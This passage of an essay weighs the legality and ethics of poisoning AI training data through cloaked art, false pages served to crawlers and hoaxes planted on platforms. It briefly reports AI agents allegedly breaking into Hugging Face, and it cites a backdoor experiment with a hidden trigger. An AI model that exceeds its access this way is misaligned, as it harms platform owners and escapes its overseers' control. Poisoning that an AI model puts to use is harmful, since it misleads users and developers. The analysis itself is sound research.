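An artist who cloaks their own pictures and posts them on their own website is probably acting lawfully in both countries. The artist needs nobody's permission to alter the pictures and sends nothing to an AI company, because the company's crawler makes the copy. A court could interpret "transmission" broadly enough to cover this, as one did when it applied the American statute to a radio signal that jammed emergency services. The court would still have to explain why the cloaking was unauthorised.

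Artists' intentions vary. Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's makers, says the real issue is consent and compensation. But The Week also quotes the illustrator Eva Toorenent, who hopes companies will think twice because they risk "destroying their entire model". A prosecutor could use a remark like that as evidence of intent, though intent alone isn't an offence.

Contracts matter less here. Tanner and colleagues of Monash University, in an April 2026 article that the technology site Stuff republished, say that interfering with an AI model would probably breach the company's terms of service. That applies to the company's customers, but an artist who has never opened an account has not agreed to those terms. The artist may still have agreed to the terms of a site that hosts the pictures. Defamation law is rarely relevant, since a cloaked picture of a dog contains no claim about anyone.

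Bick (2024), in a newsletter for lawyers, calls AI poisoning a "legal self-help technique". The Australian Federal Police have also taken up the method. Their *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool that alters images to hinder people who make deepfakes or AI-generated child abuse material. This suggests that the police don't regard poisoning as criminal in itself, though it doesn't settle the law.

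### Serving false pages to crawlers that ignore a site's rules

A site owner who asks crawlers to stay away has little legal backing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block*, robots.txt has no legal weight of its own, and one person it quotes says that most scraping bots ignore it. In a case involving the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court held that the American ban on access "without authorization" doesn't apply to public websites. Owners can ban scraping in their terms of service, but Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, says it isn't always clear when such terms are enforceable. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright infringement and breach of contract among the other claims an owner might bring.

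A legal claim against a scraper doesn't give a website owner the right to damage the scraper's systems. The owner's better defence is that the crawler requested the page, the owner's own server supplied it, and nobody had promised the crawler's operator that the page would be true.

That defence is weakest on intent. An owner who runs a tarpit to keep a small server working can say the purpose was to protect it. Poison Fountain's members would find that much harder to argue, because their stated wish to "inflict damage" is close to the wording of the offence. Participating owners may not share that wish, but they would have trouble denying that they knew about it.

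In Britain, the closest precedent may be *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that people who accept email don't consent to a flood of messages meant to disrupt their system. A court could similarly find that a company that collects web pages doesn't consent to pages designed to corrupt its model. But Lennon sent his emails unasked, whereas the company's crawler fetches the pages itself, and the company is a less sympathetic victim if its crawler ignored a request to stay away.

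Defamation is a smaller risk that owners could easily overlook. Some of the falsehoods that software generates may be about real people, and an owner who passes them on unread might be liable for them.

### Planting falsehoods on someone else's platform

Protesters are most at risk on someone else's platform, because they have usually agreed to its rules. Penalties are usually mild. Stack Overflow suspended one protesting user for seven days, and Reddit has left r/poisonai open. After *Van Buren*, breaking a website's rules is probably not hacking in itself. Returning after a specific warning is riskier. In a 2016 case that Calo and colleagues describe, a court held that a company broke the American anti-hacking statute by continuing to send automated messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

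Sending large numbers of messages also increases the legal risk. In a 2011 case against a labour union, an appeals court treated floods of calls and emails as damage because they reduced a home builder's ability to use its systems. That is the nearest precedent for brigading by protesters. The nearest for dishonest ratings is probably a 2018 dispute in Oregon, in which a video company accused an advertiser of flooding its YouTube channel with "dislikes". Proskauer reports that the dispute was over whether this counted as access without authorisation. Because both cases concern floods of messages or votes, they offer little guidance on a single false post, which the platform stores and displays normally.

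The most relevant law is defamation, which protects people from false statements of fact that damage their reputations. Announcing that JD Vance had died of rabies probably didn't do that, since dying isn't disgraceful, but the claim that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recommended the bite is more likely to be defamatory. An American public figure would have to prove that the hoaxers knew the story was false or didn't care whether it was, which wouldn't be hard with a deliberate hoax. The hoaxers' best defence would be that no reasonable reader could believe it. That defence is stronger for a post about spider powers and red crayon than for the sober version on WKNA49, and it is hard to reconcile with their hope that AI systems would repeat the story as fact. In England, the person would have to show serious harm to their reputation. Falsely claiming that a real local firm sells faulty brakes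 would be much riskier legally than joking about a vice president.

The best-known computer-crime lawsuit over AI in 2026 was against an AI company, OpenAI. A legal advocacy group sued it in September after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group alleges that OpenAI introduced a "computer contaminant", which California law forbids (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The case could matter to saboteurs if the court explains what counts as a contaminant. The law defines the term as a set of computer instructions, so it might cover some poisoned code but probably not false prose. The group also relies on a new California rule that defendants who used AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the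 harm autonomously. The same rule might apply to a protester whose software generated a damaging falsehood.

### The civil-disobedience argument

Some sabotage could be morally justified even if it is illegal. Tanner and colleagues start from the idea that breaking the law can be right when legal practices cause serious injustice. They suggest that AI companies, with governments' approval, may be violating people's rights to privacy, copyright, secure work, good education and safety. They add that sabotage has long been part of collective action against injustice, and they see data poisoning as a modern version of it. They conclude that poisoning data to prevent such harms may be ethical civil disobedience, and quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

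Few people would reject the starting point, but people disagree about whether AI companies are committing serious injustice. Artists and writers have the most concrete complaint because they can point to particular works that a company copied without asking or paying. Mass unemployment is still a prediction, and a protester can't easily show which company would be to blame for it. Supporters of sabotage can reply that resistance would be pointless if it waited until millions of people had lost their jobs.

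Comparisons with earlier protests help saboteurs less than they seem to. Tanner and colleagues mention the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, but a boycott is closer to a data strike, because it withholds business without corrupting anything. They also mention hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. This is a much closer parallel to sabotage, but the guests suffered before the owner did. Supporters could answer that strikes also inconvenience customers and that most people accept this. But a guest notices salt in the coffee at once, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never notice a false answer.

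Poisoning also seems unlikely to prevent the harms on the list, which include suicide and damage to elections. A chatbot that gives worse answers to a suicidal person or a voter makes those harms more likely. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much and that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. The best reply is that visible failures would teach people to trust AI less, as the rabies hoax may have done. That argument justifies only falsehoods absurd enough for readers to recognise.

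### Openness, non-violence, penalties and last resort

Rawls and many others expect civil disobedience to be public and non-violent, and expect participants to accept the legal penalty. Many also expect them to have tried lawful means first.

Saboteurs have difficulty acting openly. Vincent and colleagues observe that poisoning generally involves deception, and a company that knows which pages are poisoned can delete them. Members of r/poisonai recruit in public but present their stories as true, while workers who give their employers useless documents must do so secretly. Disclosure is possible when the aim is deterrence. *Train in Vain* (2026), which describes a way to poison code without breaking it, recommends that owners announce the poison in a file accompanying the dataset and offer clean copies to authorised users. An honest developer then knows to ask for a clean copy, and anyone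 who trains on the poisoned data anyway has been warned.

Protest sabotage is non-violent in the ordinary sense, unlike smashing an AI institute's windows. *Hijacking Text Heritage*, which defends data poisoning, stresses that any resistance must be non-violent and rejects vigilantism. That condition is harder to meet if a false answer from a poisoned model could lead to someone being injured.

Most saboteurs don't accept penalties either. Poison Fountain's members are anonymous, and some reportedly work for the companies they want to damage. They could reply that nobody has charged them with anything, and that whistleblowers also need anonymity to keep their jobs. In the United States, a moral justification wouldn't protect them in court. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) notes that constitutional law doesn't formally recognise a right to resist.

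Whether sabotage is a last resort depends on the protester. An artist can block crawlers, sue, or ask to opt out, but each option has limits. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) points out that OpenAI's opt-out form covers only future datasets, so it doesn't help with pictures OpenAI has already collected. Even Spawning AI, a startup that compiles do-not-train lists, has worked on a poisoning tool called Kudurru, according to Communications of the ACM. Someone who posts hoaxes about politicians on Reddit has a weaker claim to have run out of options, since critics of AI can campaign, vote and publish true examples of its mistakes.

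An act that fails these conditions isn't necessarily wrong. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert and even uncivil lawbreaking can sometimes be justified. Artists who cloak their own pictures probably don't need a justification for lawbreaking, because they aren't breaking the law.

### The self-defence argument

Many artists see cloaking as self-defence rather than disobedience, and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI* describes it the same way. On this view, companies ignore requests to leave the work alone, and a cloaked picture harms only those who take it without asking. The Nightshade paper adds that large companies have promised to obey robots.txt, but smaller ones have no incentive to.

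This argument is a good one for a picture on the artist's own website, but it depends on the poison reaching only people who ignored a request. Cloaked pictures and false pages can also end up in public archives, where a university or a volunteer project may find them years later without any sign that the owner objected. A site owner could strengthen the argument by telling crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages, so that only crawlers that disobeyed would collect them, but the public Nepenthes maze doesn't do this.

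Vincent and colleagues note that harming a technology company through poisoning generally requires affecting the model's other users, who took nothing from the artist. Supporters can reply that a company is responsible for what it sells and chose the risk by training on unchecked material. That is partly right, but a saboteur who expects users to receive false answers shares the responsibility. The seriousness of the harm depends on the error. A user who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat loses a few seconds, while a programmer who unknowingly copies a reversed condition could lose a customer's data.

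### Small developers and volunteers

Poisoning may hurt small developers more than the companies that protesters most dislike. A rich company can buy licensed data, build detectors and retrain a damaged model, while a small project often relies on public datasets and filters. *Train in Vain* advises against using its method by default on collaborative open-source projects, or on datasets whose owners want anyone to be able to train on them.

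Protesters might answer that small developers can also copy work without permission, and that a small budget doesn't excuse it. But that argument doesn't apply to developers who use only material with the owner's consent, and poisoned data on a shared platform can reach them too. Large companies can also use these tools. The Nightshade paper suggests that Disney might use Nightshade on its pictures of Cinderella.

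Poisoning public sources also harms the volunteers who maintain them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes how someone could poison Wikipedia, but the researchers made no edits to the site because they didn't want to harm its editors. A protester who plants falsehoods there creates work for those editors and misleads human readers, whether or not an AI company trains on the page. The self-defence argument doesn't justify this, because Wikipedia's volunteers haven't taken anything from the protester.

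### Medicine, science and safety-critical code

Objections to poisoning are most serious where a mistake could injure someone. A false drug dose or a fault in a medical device's software could hurt people who have never used a chatbot. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) warns that malicious actors could use poisoned datasets to make AI research systems produce large-scale scientific fraud. The researchers kept their own poisoned data off the public internet and protected it with a password. Poison Fountain's operators don't restrict access to their faulty code, because they want as many crawlers as possible to collect it, and they can't know what people will build with it.

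Defenders of such sabotage can fairly say that hospitals and engineers shouldn't rely on unchecked AI output, and that a model that fails because of a few bad web pages was never safe enough for their work. Much of the blame therefore falls on whoever deploys the model, but that doesn't justify protesters adding to the danger, especially when they could easily avoid medical subjects and code.

### Whether it matters that sabotage may not work

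The evidence that sabotage has little effect on leading models weakens both sides' arguments. TechRadar warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", but if poisoned pages barely change a model, they will rarely mislead its users. They also won't save anyone's job or force a company to pay for licences. A protester who justifies sabotage by its large effect can't fairly call that effect negligible when answering for the harm. Tanner and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that 250 poisoned documents could compromise a model of any size, because in the experiment behind that number, the model misbehaved only after a hidden trigger.

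Deterrence could partly justify sabotage, because a company may pay to avoid poisoned data even if the poison never reaches a user. Sabotage can also have symbolic value. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* argues that Glaze and Nightshade unite artists even when they fail technically, and quotes Jingna Zhang, founder of the art platform Cara, who sees Glaze as a "very first step" towards people building tools together. But if the tools give artists a false sense of security, their failure would most harm the artists who trusted them.
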